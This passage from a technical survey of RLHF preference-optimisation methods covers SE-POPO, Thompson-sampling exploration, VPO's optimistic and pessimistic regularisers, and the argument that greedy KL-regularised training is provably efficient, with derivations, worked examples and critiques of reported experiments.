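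The method of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, makes two changes. The first replaces the attainable reward in the bonus with a predicted win rate against a sampling policy $\pi_{\text{sam}}$, which supplies the second response:

$$G(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big].$$

The learner can then control its regret in win rates, which labels measure directly. Converting this back into rewards is safe as long as the opponent $y'$ is not too weak. If $y^*$ is the best response and $y$ leads $y'$ by at most 1, then

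$$r^*(x,y^*) - r^*(x,y) \le 20R_{\max}\big[P(y^* \succ y' \mid x) - P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The second change is to update the sampling policy so that it becomes a stronger opponent. SE-POPO starts with the reference policy as the sampling policy, trains against it for a number of rounds, and uses the resulting policy as the next sampling policy. When the sampling policy's reward is far below that of the best response, the best response wins almost every comparison against it. A trained policy with a nearly equal win rate must then win well over half of its comparisons, so its reward is higher than the sampling policy's by at least a fixed amount. About $R_{\max}$ repetitions are therefore enough to make the sampling policy good enough for the inequality to apply.

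Coming within $\epsilon$ of the best reward takes on the order of $dR_{\max}^7/\epsilon^2$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. When the reward range $R_{\max}$ is 10, $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million, while the corresponding factor for XPO, $e^{4R_{\max}}$, is about $10^{17}$. Both figures leave out constants. A seventh power is still impractical, so the result matters mainly because it shows that the exponential dependence is avoidable. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, although Chen and colleagues extend it to more general models. It also requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, which leaves very little KL penalty.

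An experiment with iterative DPO supports the explanation. After three iterations, the model beat the starting model 91% of the time when both responses came from the latest policy, and 89% when one came from the starting model. With one response from the starting model, the distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third iterations, as expected once the policy wins nearly every comparison. These results conflict with XPO's theory, which uses reference responses to ensure exploration. SE-POPO addresses the conflict by changing the opponent only at intervals.

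The bonus in SE-POPO also needs fresh samples from the policy during each update, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow. The version they trained drops the part that needs these samples and keeps $\sigma(-\beta\log(\pi(y' \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)))$, averaged over the sampling policy's responses. Like XPO and SELM, it explores by lowering the probability of responses that a model has already given. This also favours longer answers, since a long text usually has a lower probability than a short one.

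### Measuring uncertainty explicitly

Another line of work estimates the uncertainty and uses it to decide which responses judges should compare. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses an epistemic neural network, a reward model $r(x,y \mid z)$ with an extra random input $z$. Each value of $z$ gives a different reward function. Training fits all of them to the same labels, while a penalty keeps the parameters near their random starting values. The functions' predictions converge where labels are plentiful but still differ elsewhere, so their spread measures uncertainty.

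For each prompt, a fixed language model, Gemini Nano, writes 100 candidate responses, and an exploration rule picks two of them for comparison. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four rules:

- Passive exploration takes two random samples from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration favours candidates with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair for which the reward functions disagree most about the winner.
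- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward function at random and takes its top candidate, then draws others until one has a different favourite.

Suppose response A's reward is known to be 1, B's is equally likely to be 0 or 2, C's is equally likely to be −6 or −2, and D's is known to be −4. The chance that C beats D is either 12% or 88%, and the chance that A beats B is either 73% or 27%. Infomax compares C with D because the chance of winning is most uncertain for that pair, although neither can be the best response. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, which can help show which of the four is best. This method is similar to optimism but randomised. It tries a response as often as that response looks best under a plausible reward function, without computing an upper bound.

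Double Thompson sampling needed the fewest labels in the tests, and Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that did not use uncertainty estimates. The language model stayed fixed, and the system answered each prompt by generating several responses and returning the one with the highest estimated reward. Choosing better pairs to label therefore makes each label more useful but does not make rare responses more likely to appear. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.01$, only about 1 in 2,700 batches of 100 candidates would contain response A.

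Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, removed this restriction by updating the language model as labels arrived. Their reward model adds 100 pairs of small networks to a shared 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, increasing the parameter count by less than 5%. One network in each pair keeps its random starting values, and the other learns from the labels. For every prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, and the judge receives the pair of responses with the largest variance in predicted choice. For a question about the sentiment of a text, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

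The method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. This tenfold reduction reflects both choosing informative pairs and training online, because the offline method used labels only for responses from the starting model. In both studies, a larger AI model simulated the human judges and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the results do not show how well the method works with people whose choices do not fit that model. The 100 reward functions also share one representation of the text, so they can all miss the same distinction between responses. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

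## Value-incentivised preference optimisation: one objective, two signs

RPO uses the DPO loss plus a loss for imitating sample answers, while XPO and SELM subtract almost the same loss. Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO) derives both changes from one objective. Its extra term has one sign when new labels will arrive and the opposite sign when the dataset is fixed. Cen, Mei and colleagues developed VPO independently of the other three methods, at about the same time. They started from the reward bias that Kumar and Becker had used for online control and extended it to fixed datasets. They wanted to apply optimism and pessimism to a large language model without computing confidence intervals.

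### The attainable value as a regulariser

Let $J^*(r) = \max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ be the value that the best policy would reach if $r$ were the true reward, and let $\ell(r)$ be the total Bradley-Terry loss of $r$ on the comparisons. VPO fits the reward by solving

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big\{\ell(r) - s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)\big\}, \qquad s = +1 \text{ online}, \quad s = -1 \text{ offline},$$

and then uses the best policy for $\hat r$. The number $\alpha > 0$ sets the strength of the correction. With $s = +1$, this is the reward-biased fit from the section on optimism. With $s = -1$, the fit favours a reward function under which even the best policy gains little, so the policy does not depend on an advantage that the data fail to support.

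As it stands, this problem has no solution. Adding a shift $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt gives $J^*(r + c) = J^*(r) + \mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]$ but does not affect comparisons. The online fit could therefore improve its objective without limit by raising all rewards together, and the offline fit by lowering them.

Cen and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing the calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ in advance and considering only reward functions with

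$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] = 0.$$

Any other constant would work as well as zero. The condition applies to the average over all prompts, so rewards can still rise on one prompt and fall on another. This is harmless because $J^*$ is also an average over prompts.

With the level fixed, $J^*(r)$ measures how far the average reward of the best policy for $r$ exceeds that of the calibration policy, minus the KL penalty. The choice of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ therefore affects what VPO learns, because it determines which responses serve as the baseline for the others.

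### From a reward to a policy loss

Computing $J^*(r)$ directly would require the sum $Z(x)$ over all possible responses. The closed form for the best policy $\pi_r$ avoids this. It implies that

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x)$$

for every response $y$. The average of the left-hand side over responses from $\pi_r$ is $J^*(r)$. Since the right-hand side is the same for every response to a prompt, an average over the calibration policy's responses gives the same result:

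$$J^*(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The last step uses the condition that the average calibrated reward is zero. Substituting this expression for $J^*$, and DPO's expression for the reward in $\ell$, gives a loss for the policy alone:

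$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + s\,\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is missing because it does not depend on $\pi$. Training can search over policies without imposing the calibration condition, since any policy's implicit reward can be shifted to satisfy it.

Apart from a constant, the added expectation equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cal}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Online VPO therefore pushes the policy away from the calibration policy, and offline VPO pulls it closer. Each training step needs only the log-probabilities of some calibration responses, with no separate reward model. Treating each token as a separate decision leads to the same loss, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

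### Which calibration policy gives which method

Cen and colleagues interpret RPO, XPO and SELM as versions of VPO with different calibration policies. If the calibration policy is the reference policy in the offline setting, the added term is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the penalty that Fisch and colleagues derived from a family of reward models. Calibrating on the winning responses instead gives a term like the one in RPO and a loss similar to that of DPO-Positive, which was designed to stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred answers.

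| Calibration policy | Offline, pulled towards it | Online, pushed away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | DPO with the penalty of Fisch and colleagues | XPO, SELM |
| Winning responses | RPO; similar to DPO-Positive | |
| Losing responses | | VPO's language model experiments |

The table compares only the losses, but online methods also differ in which policies generate the responses being compared. The theoretical version of VPO draws both responses from the current policy, while the theoretical version of XPO draws one from the current policy and one from the reference policy.

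### The three responses again

In the running example with $\beta = 1$ and 1,000 comparisons of A with B, DPO requires A to be three times as likely as B but doesn't determine C's probability. Suppose the calibration policy, like the reference policy, is uniform, and $\alpha$ is positive but so small that the three-to-one ratio barely changes. The added term's only role is then to determine C's probability.

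Write $c$ for $\pi(C)$, so that $\pi(A) = \tfrac34(1-c)$ and $\pi(B) = \tfrac14(1-c)$. The average log-probability under the calibration policy is

$$\tfrac13\Big[2\log(1-c) + \log c\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

Offline VPO maximises this quantity. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2/(1-c) = 1/c$, so $c = 1/3$. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, the same as RPO with the reference policy as its baseline. With any calibration policy, the same calculation gives C exactly the probability that the calibration policy gives it, so the choice of calibration policy determines how cautious offline VPO is about missing responses.

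Online VPO minimises the same quantity, which tends to minus infinity as $c$ approaches 0 or 1, so the loss has no lower bound for any positive $\alpha$. Limiting the size of the rewards restores a solution. When the limit exceeds $\log 3$ (about 1.1), giving C the largest permitted reward yields the highest attainable value.

| Version | $r(A)$ | $r(B)$ | $r(C)$ | $J^*$ | $\pi(A)$ | $\pi(B)$ | $\pi(C)$ |
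|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Online, rewards limited to ±2 | −0.45 | −1.55 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Online, rewards limited to ±5 | −1.95 | −3.05 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |

As the limit rises, C's probability approaches 1. The rewards of A and B fall at the same time, because the three rewards must average zero.

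A larger $\alpha$ also affects the responses that judges have compared. In the offline version of this example, the added term is equivalent to giving A and B $\alpha/3$ extra wins each. The theoretically recommended value is $\alpha = \sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, which adds the equivalent of about 10.5 wins to each and lowers the ratio of A to B from 3 to 2.92.

### Why the offline version is pessimistic

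Offline VPO reverses the order of max-min pessimism. It first chooses a reward with a low attainable value and then finds the best policy for it:

$$\min_r \max_\pi \big\{\ell(r) + \alpha J(r,\pi)\big\}.$$

Cen and colleagues show that the two orders agree when rewards are linear in their parameters. In that case the objective is convex in $r$ and strictly concave in $\pi$. Let $\hat r$ be the solution and $\hat\pi$ its best policy. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of $\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ at $\hat r$ equals the slope of $J(r,\hat\pi)$ with the policy held fixed. Since $\hat r$ minimises the first function plus $\ell(r)/\alpha$, convexity implies that it also minimises the second function plus $\ell(r)/\alpha$. The pair $(\hat r,\hat\pi)$ is therefore a saddle point, meaning that neither a different reward nor a different policy can improve its own side of the objective. It follows that

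$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{J(r,\pi) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

For each policy, the inner minimum corresponds to a worst case over reward functions that fit the data within some margin. The margin depends on $\alpha$ and the policy, and VPO does not need to compute it.

In the running example, raising C's calibrated reward by 1 lowers the rewards of A and B by 1/2 each. Under a policy with $\pi(C) = 0.2$, this changes the average reward by $0.2 - 0.8/2 = -0.2$. The comparisons do not involve C, so the adversary can repeat the change without worsening the fit to the data and drive the value down without limit. If $\pi(C) = 0.9$, lowering C's reward has the same effect. The gains and losses cancel only at $\pi(C) = 1/3$, where the worst-case value is 0.10, as in the table.

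A pessimistic method leaves C at its reference share instead of eliminating it because the adversary attacks the policy's advantage over the calibration policy. The calibration policy produces C a third of the time, so matching that share is the only safe choice.

Optimism has a simpler justification. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that online VPO is the Lagrangian form of a constrained problem, which is to maximise value over both the reward and the policy while keeping the reward's fit within a fixed margin of the best. Because both steps are maximisations, their order does not matter. Only the pessimistic interpretation therefore needs the convexity that Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic for language models.

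### The offline guarantee

Both of VPO's theorems assume that $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ with $d$ known features, where $\phi(x,y)$ has length at most 1. The true parameter and the learned ones have length at most $R$, so every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$. (The paper calls this limit $C$.) Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of feature differences from the analysis of Zhu and colleagues, and write $\|v\|_{\text{data}}$ for $\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}v\|$, which is large when $v$ points in a direction that judges have rarely compared. With $N$ comparisons, $\alpha = \sqrt N$ and $\lambda = 1/N$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

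$$J^*(r^*) - J(r^*,\hat\pi) \le O\left(\frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi]\big\|_{\text{data}} + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt N}\right),$$

where

$$C_1 = e^R\Big(\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)} + \kappa_D\Big) + R, \qquad C_2 = e^R\kappa_D^2 + R\kappa_D + 1,$$

$$\kappa_D = \big\|\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\phi]\big\|_{\text{data}}.$$

The proof splits the loss into the same three parts as the proof of Zhu and colleagues. One part cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. Another measures how much $\hat r$ underestimates the value of the best policy $\pi^*$. This error comes from the ordinary error of the maximum likelihood fit and from the added term, which moves $\hat r$ away from that fit by about $\alpha e^R\kappa_D/N$. The last part measures how much $\hat r$ overestimates the value of $\hat\pi$. The saddle point limits it to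 $(\ell(\hat r) - \ell(r^*))/\alpha$, which is small because $\hat r$ cannot fit the data much worse than the true reward does.

Unlike the bound of Zhu and colleagues, this one depends on the learned policy as well as the best one, through $\kappa_D$. Good data about the best policy alone therefore do not guarantee a small loss. The proof shows that $\kappa_D^2 \le 4/(\lambda_{\min} + \lambda)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If judges have never compared responses along some direction, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero and the upper limit on $\kappa_D^2$ is $4N$. The term $C_2/\sqrt N$ could then grow with the dataset instead of shrinking.

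The worst case need not occur. If each of the three responses in the running example has its own feature, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, but $\kappa_D$ is only about 1/6. The learned policy gives C the same share as the calibration policy, so the two differ only in how they divide the rest between A and B, a pair that judges have compared 1,000 times.

A separate weakness is that the other coverage term contains the best policy's average features without subtracting a baseline. When each response has its own feature, comparisons cannot detect a change that raises all rewards equally, so the norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$ and the bound does not shrink as $N$ grows. Because the calibration condition already fixes the overall reward level, the proof could subtract the calibration policy's average features, as Zhu and colleagues subtract $v$. This would remove the problem when the data cover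 the responses involved.

### The regret bound and its exponential factor

For online VPO, let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio $\pi_{\text{cal}}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim e^{2R + R/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T}, \qquad \alpha = e^{-(2R + R/\beta)}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\kappa\min\{d\log T,\,T\}}}.$$

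Collecting $M$ comparisons in each round divides the bound by $\sqrt M$ and multiplies $\alpha$ by the same amount.

Cen and colleagues emphasise that the growth with $\sqrt T$ matches that of standard algorithms with upper confidence bounds. The proof follows the argument for reward-biased learning in the section on optimism, where errors on past comparisons limit errors on new responses. The exponential factor arises from two steps in applying this argument to VPO:

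- Converting errors in predicted choices into errors in reward differences costs a factor of about $e^{2R}$, because lopsided comparisons reveal little, as they do for XPO.
- Both responses in a comparison come from the current policy, but the proof needs the error relative to the calibration policy. Some calibration responses may be rarer under the current policy than under the reference policy by a factor of up to $e^{2R/\beta}$. This factor multiplies the squared error, so it adds $e^{R/\beta}$ to the regret, along with $\sqrt\kappa$.

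| $\beta$, with $R = 1$ | Factor $e^{2R+R/\beta}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 160,000 |
| 0.02 | $4 \times 10^{22}$ |

Li and Yan note that InstructGPT worked best with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is informative only after more than about $e^{24}\kappa d$ rounds, or 26 billion times $\kappa d$. Before then, it is weaker than the trivial bound that comes from bounded rewards limiting the loss in each round. The recommended $\alpha$ shrinks by the same exponential factor, so the recommended optimism is almost zero at small $\beta$. Xie and colleagues cite the dependence on $\beta$ as a major difference from XPO, whose guarantee avoids it and also covers nonlinear rewards. A recent monograph, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), restates VPO's bound with the same exponential factor.

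### When VPO compares the wrong responses

Li and Yan show by example that VPO can be this slow, so the factor is not the result of a loose proof. Their example has a single prompt with three responses. The response $a_0$ has reward 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ have reward 0. All three are equally likely under the reference policy, while the calibration policy gives $a_0$ more than half the time.

Suppose the first comparison is between $a_1$ and $a_2$, or between one of them and itself, which happens with probability 4/9. The rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ relative to $a_0$ are then completely uncertain, so optimism sets both as high as possible. The next policy gives $a_0$ a probability of at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where rewards run from 0 to $r_{\max}$. VPO again compares $a_1$ with $a_2$, which gives no information about how either compares with $a_0$.

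Li and Yan prove that, for any $\alpha$, the policy's value has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 1/2 below the best value until round $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$. With $r_{\max} = 1$, that is about 11,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ and 240 million at $\beta = 0.05$. The proof requires a calibration policy that favours the best response, which would be an odd choice in practice.

However, a uniform calibration policy can cause similar trouble in the running example. With rewards limited to ±5, online VPO gives C a probability of 0.9987 after the first 1,000 comparisons. Both new responses are then C in all but about one round in 390. Until a comparison includes A or B, the policy keeps giving C, even if C is terrible.

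Drawing one response from the calibration policy would resolve both cases, and XPO does this with the reference policy. Li and Yan show that this remedy can itself fail when the opponent is too weak, a problem Chen and colleagues also identified. In Li and Yan's second example, the common response has a reward of 0, and two rare ones have rewards of $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max} - 2$. If the reference policy gives each rare response probability $1/k$, then with probability at least $1/64$ the policy's value stays at least 0.01 below the best value for $\min(k, e^{r_{\max}}/2)$ rounds.

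Li and Yan propose using the latest policy as the calibration policy and comparing its responses with those of the previous round's policy. The comparison policy then improves along with the learner, and the comparisons measure the differences that the optimistic term treats as uncertain. For a problem with one prompt and a finite list of responses, they prove a regret bound that grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no factor exponential in the reward range or in $1/\beta$. The exponent is close to 1/2 when $\beta$ is small and reaches 2/3 at $\beta = 1$. The bound supports the new way of choosing comparisons, but it gives no usable guarantee for real training because it also grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model.

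### Experiments on synthetic problems

Cen and colleagues tested VPO on two synthetic problems and three language tasks. Every experiment compares VPO with methods that lack the added term. None reverses the term's sign on the same data, so the results do not directly test the claim that training should use pessimism with a fixed dataset and optimism when collecting new feedback.

One synthetic problem has a single prompt and 10 responses, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The other has random prompts, 50 responses and rewards that are linear in 10 features. In both, the reference policy generated the offline data and was also the calibration policy. Each online round added five comparisons, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

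With a suitable $\alpha$, online VPO had slightly higher regret than the best-fit method in the first 100 rounds but lower total regret after 1,000. This is what one would expect from exploration, which gives up some reward early for more reward later. Offline VPO came closer to the best policy at every dataset size.

These problems are much easier than the ones that motivate exploration. In the 10-response problem, $\beta$ is 1 and each response has a reference probability of at least 3.9%, so ordinary sampling soon tries them all. The best policy also stays near the reference policy, because the closed form changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 2.7. Cen and colleagues chose large values of $\beta$ to make the differences between methods easier to see, and these values also keep the exponential factor in the regret bound modest.

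### Pessimism on multiple-choice questions

The offline language experiment used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,119 training questions, Cen and colleagues paired the correct answer with each of three wrong answers, which gave 3,357 comparisons. They trained Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned Google model, and the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The baselines were DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. They trained for 3,000 steps and tested on 1,172 questions every 500 steps.

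Cen and colleagues report that DPO's accuracy fell substantially after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO kept its accuracy. They attribute the difference to pessimism, which prevents the policy from exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

The calibration policy suggests a simpler explanation. It was the distribution of correct answers, so the added term trained the model to give the correct answer. Ordinary supervised training on the same answers might have been just as stable, but the experiment did not include it as a baseline. The task also differs from the usual problem of missing data, because each answer is a single letter and the comparisons for a question include all the options. The unseen responses are therefore texts that do not answer the question in the required form, and imitating correct answers is an effective way to keep their probability low. The result shows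 that the loss derived from pessimism can prevent a decline seen with DPO, but not that the method handles good and bad unseen answers sensibly.

### Optimism in summarisation

In the first online experiment, a small PaLM 2 model summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A larger PaLM 2 model judged pairs of summaries both during training and in the final comparisons. The baseline was online DPO. Cen and colleagues tried $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, dividing each by $\sqrt{1+\text{steps}}$ as training proceeded, so the term weighted by $\alpha$ was about 70 times weaker at the end than at the start.

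VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than that of online DPO, especially with the larger $\alpha$, but ended higher. After 5,000 steps, the direct comparison gave these results:

| VPO against online DPO | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 44.67% | 14.31% | 41.01% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 44.98% | 14.31% | 40.70% |

VPO's lead is about 4 percentage points. The test would need about 2,600 prompts for a lead of 3.7 points to be two standard errors above zero. Cen and colleagues conclude that more exploration gives better results, but the tenfold increase in $\alpha$ raised the win rate by only 0.3 points.

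The trained method also differs from the one in the theorem, which requires a fixed calibration policy that does not depend on the algorithm. The experiment instead used the losing responses that the policy had produced so far. DPO already lowers the probability of a losing response, with a weight that fades once the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. VPO adds a term whose weight stays constant. If both terms are averages over the same pairs and the implicit reward favours the winner by 3, DPO pushes the loser down with a weight of 0.047. At the initial $\alpha$ of 0.1, VPO raises this to 0.147. VPO's lead over DPO could therefore come from stronger rejection of bad summaries, from exploration or from both.

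### Iterative training of Zephyr-7B

The second online experiment used Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised training. Cen and colleagues divided the 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts into four parts, using one for ordinary DPO and one for each of three rounds of VPO, with a small AI ranker, PairRM, providing new labels. The calibration policy again consisted of losing responses. For the baselines, they used Zhang and colleagues' published results for iterative DPO but left out the SELM results from the same experiments, which the table below includes. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length, and MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10.

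| Round | Iterative DPO, win rate | VPO, win rate | SELM, win rate | Iterative DPO, MT-Bench | VPO, MT-Bench | SELM, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% | 20.52% | 7.53 | 7.50 | 7.53 |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 21.84% | 7.55 | 7.62 | 7.61 |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% | 24.25% | 7.46 | 7.61 | 7.61 |

Cen and colleagues highlight the 22.53% win rate, which is 14.52 points above the starting model and slightly above DPO's best result. But the initial round of ordinary DPO had already raised the win rate from 8.01% to 15.41%, and VPO led iterative DPO for only one round. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the sampling error on each win rate is roughly 1.4 points. Chance could produce the 2-point lead in the first round, and the later differences are negligible. On MT-Bench, VPO was slightly ahead in the second and third rounds.

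The timing also conflicts with Cen and colleagues' explanation of the summarisation results, in which exploration slowed learning at first and improved it later. Here VPO led at the start and then stopped improving, while iterative DPO caught up. Selection may have contributed to the early lead. Cen and colleagues tried two ways of ranking new responses for VPO, against the two answers in the dataset or against each other, and reported the best checkpoint from the two. The DPO baseline used only the first ranking method.

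## The case that neither correction is needed

RPO, XPO and VPO all bias the fitted reward, up or down, where the data leave it uncertain. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty makes both corrections unnecessary. They study the greedy method, which optimises the uncorrected best-fit reward under the penalty. Online, it refits the reward after each new label, and every comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

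Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that, without a penalty, picking the option with the best estimate can fail badly. The KL penalty keeps some probability on every response and limits the harm from small errors in the reward.

### A policy that abandons nothing

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The closed form multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. It then divides by $Z(x)$, an average of such factors, which lies in the same range. Therefore

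$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

for every reward function $r$, however wrong it is. A rule without a penalty can drop a good option forever after one unlucky result. The greedy policy keeps giving that response at no less than $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference rate, so new labels eventually correct the estimate.

The upper limit helps in offline training because responses sampled from the reference policy cover every policy that greedy training could return, with a coverage ratio of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Wu and colleagues therefore require only that the dataset cover the reference policy.

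The assumed range of rewards is so narrow that, under the Bradley-Terry model, no response can beat another more than 73% of the time. For a range of $R$, the exponent becomes $R/\beta$, so a wide range weakens the bound as much as a small $\beta$ does.

### Why small errors in the reward cost little

For one prompt, let $u(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the error in the fitted reward, and let $\pi_t$ be the best policy for the reward $r^* + tu$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $\pi_t$ moves from the best policy $\pi^*$ to the greedy policy $\pi_1$. The derivation of the closed form showed that any policy $\pi$ falls short of the best value by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. For the greedy policy this equals

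$$J(r^*,\pi^*) - J(r^*,\pi_1) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[u(y)\big]\,dt.$$

The formula holds because the first derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $t$ is the average of $u$ under $\pi_t$ divided by $\beta$, and the second derivative is the variance of $u$ divided by $\beta^2$. If the variance never exceeds $v$, the loss is at most $v/(2\beta)$. Wu and colleagues use a slightly looser version, with the mean squared error in place of the variance.

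The loss therefore depends on the square of the error. Near the best policy, a small change in the probabilities hardly changes the objective. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, $\beta = 1$, B is better than A by 0.09, and the fit overrates A by 0.1. A rule without a penalty picks A and loses 0.09. The greedy policy gives A a probability of 50.2% instead of 47.8% and loses 0.00125 of regularised value. If the gap and the error are both ten times smaller, the loss without a penalty falls to 0.009 and the greedy policy's loss falls to 0.0000125.

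With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a maximum likelihood fit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and so does the loss. Without the penalty, the usual rate for the loss is $1/\sqrt n$. Online, the loss in round $t$ is of order $1/t$, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$.

### The guarantees and their predecessors

For the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best regularised value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of comparisons satisfies

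$$n \ge \frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

One of the $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidate reward functions must be the true one. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, and it is 1 if the reference policy wrote both responses. The online guarantee is

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,d\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|T/\delta),$$

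where $d$, called the eluder dimension, is the same kind of measure as in the regret bound for reward-biased learning.

Chen and colleagues had blamed the lack of theory for online RLHF on its reliance on passive exploration, and these theorems supply some of that theory. Earlier papers had proved the rates. Heyang Zhao, Chenlu Ye and colleagues proved a $1/n$ rate for the regularised objective in 2024, but required data that cover every policy. In 2025 two related teams used the standard corrections to go further. One used optimism to obtain logarithmic regret online, and the other used pessimism offline so that the data had to cover only the best policy. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, proved both kinds of result for preference labels, even when a randomiser flips some of the labels to protect the judges' privacy.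 The greedy theorems show that the rates hold without either correction.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also cover preferences that can be circular. They treat alignment as a game between two policies, each subject to the KL penalty, and look for the equilibrium. A response's win rate against the equilibrium policy then replaces its reward. Win rates always lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio bound requires no assumption about the range of rewards. The number of comparisons again grows with $1/\varepsilon$, rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$ as in earlier work. But the factor multiplying $1/\varepsilon$ becomes $\frac{8}{\beta}\big(e^{2/\beta} + \frac{4}{\beta^2}e^{8/\beta}\big)$, which is about 95,000 at $\beta = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{39}$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

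Their simulations use six responses, prompts with five numerical features and a main setting of $\beta = 1$. The greedy method and several optimistic methods have regret curves of almost the same shape, with the greedy curve slightly higher. The greedy method also converges in further runs at $\beta = 1/2$ and $1/3$. With so few responses and such a strong penalty, random sampling soon tries every response, so these runs do not test the conditions in which exploration should matter.

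### When only the top response matters

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even a logarithmic bound understates how well greedy training learns. Regularised regret reaches zero only when every response has exactly the right probability, but a reward model that ranks candidate answers needs only to put the best one first. Kang therefore measures temperature-zero regret, the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The name refers to sampling at a temperature of zero, where a model always gives its top choice. Training and data collection do not change, so the policy that gathers labels still samples at random.

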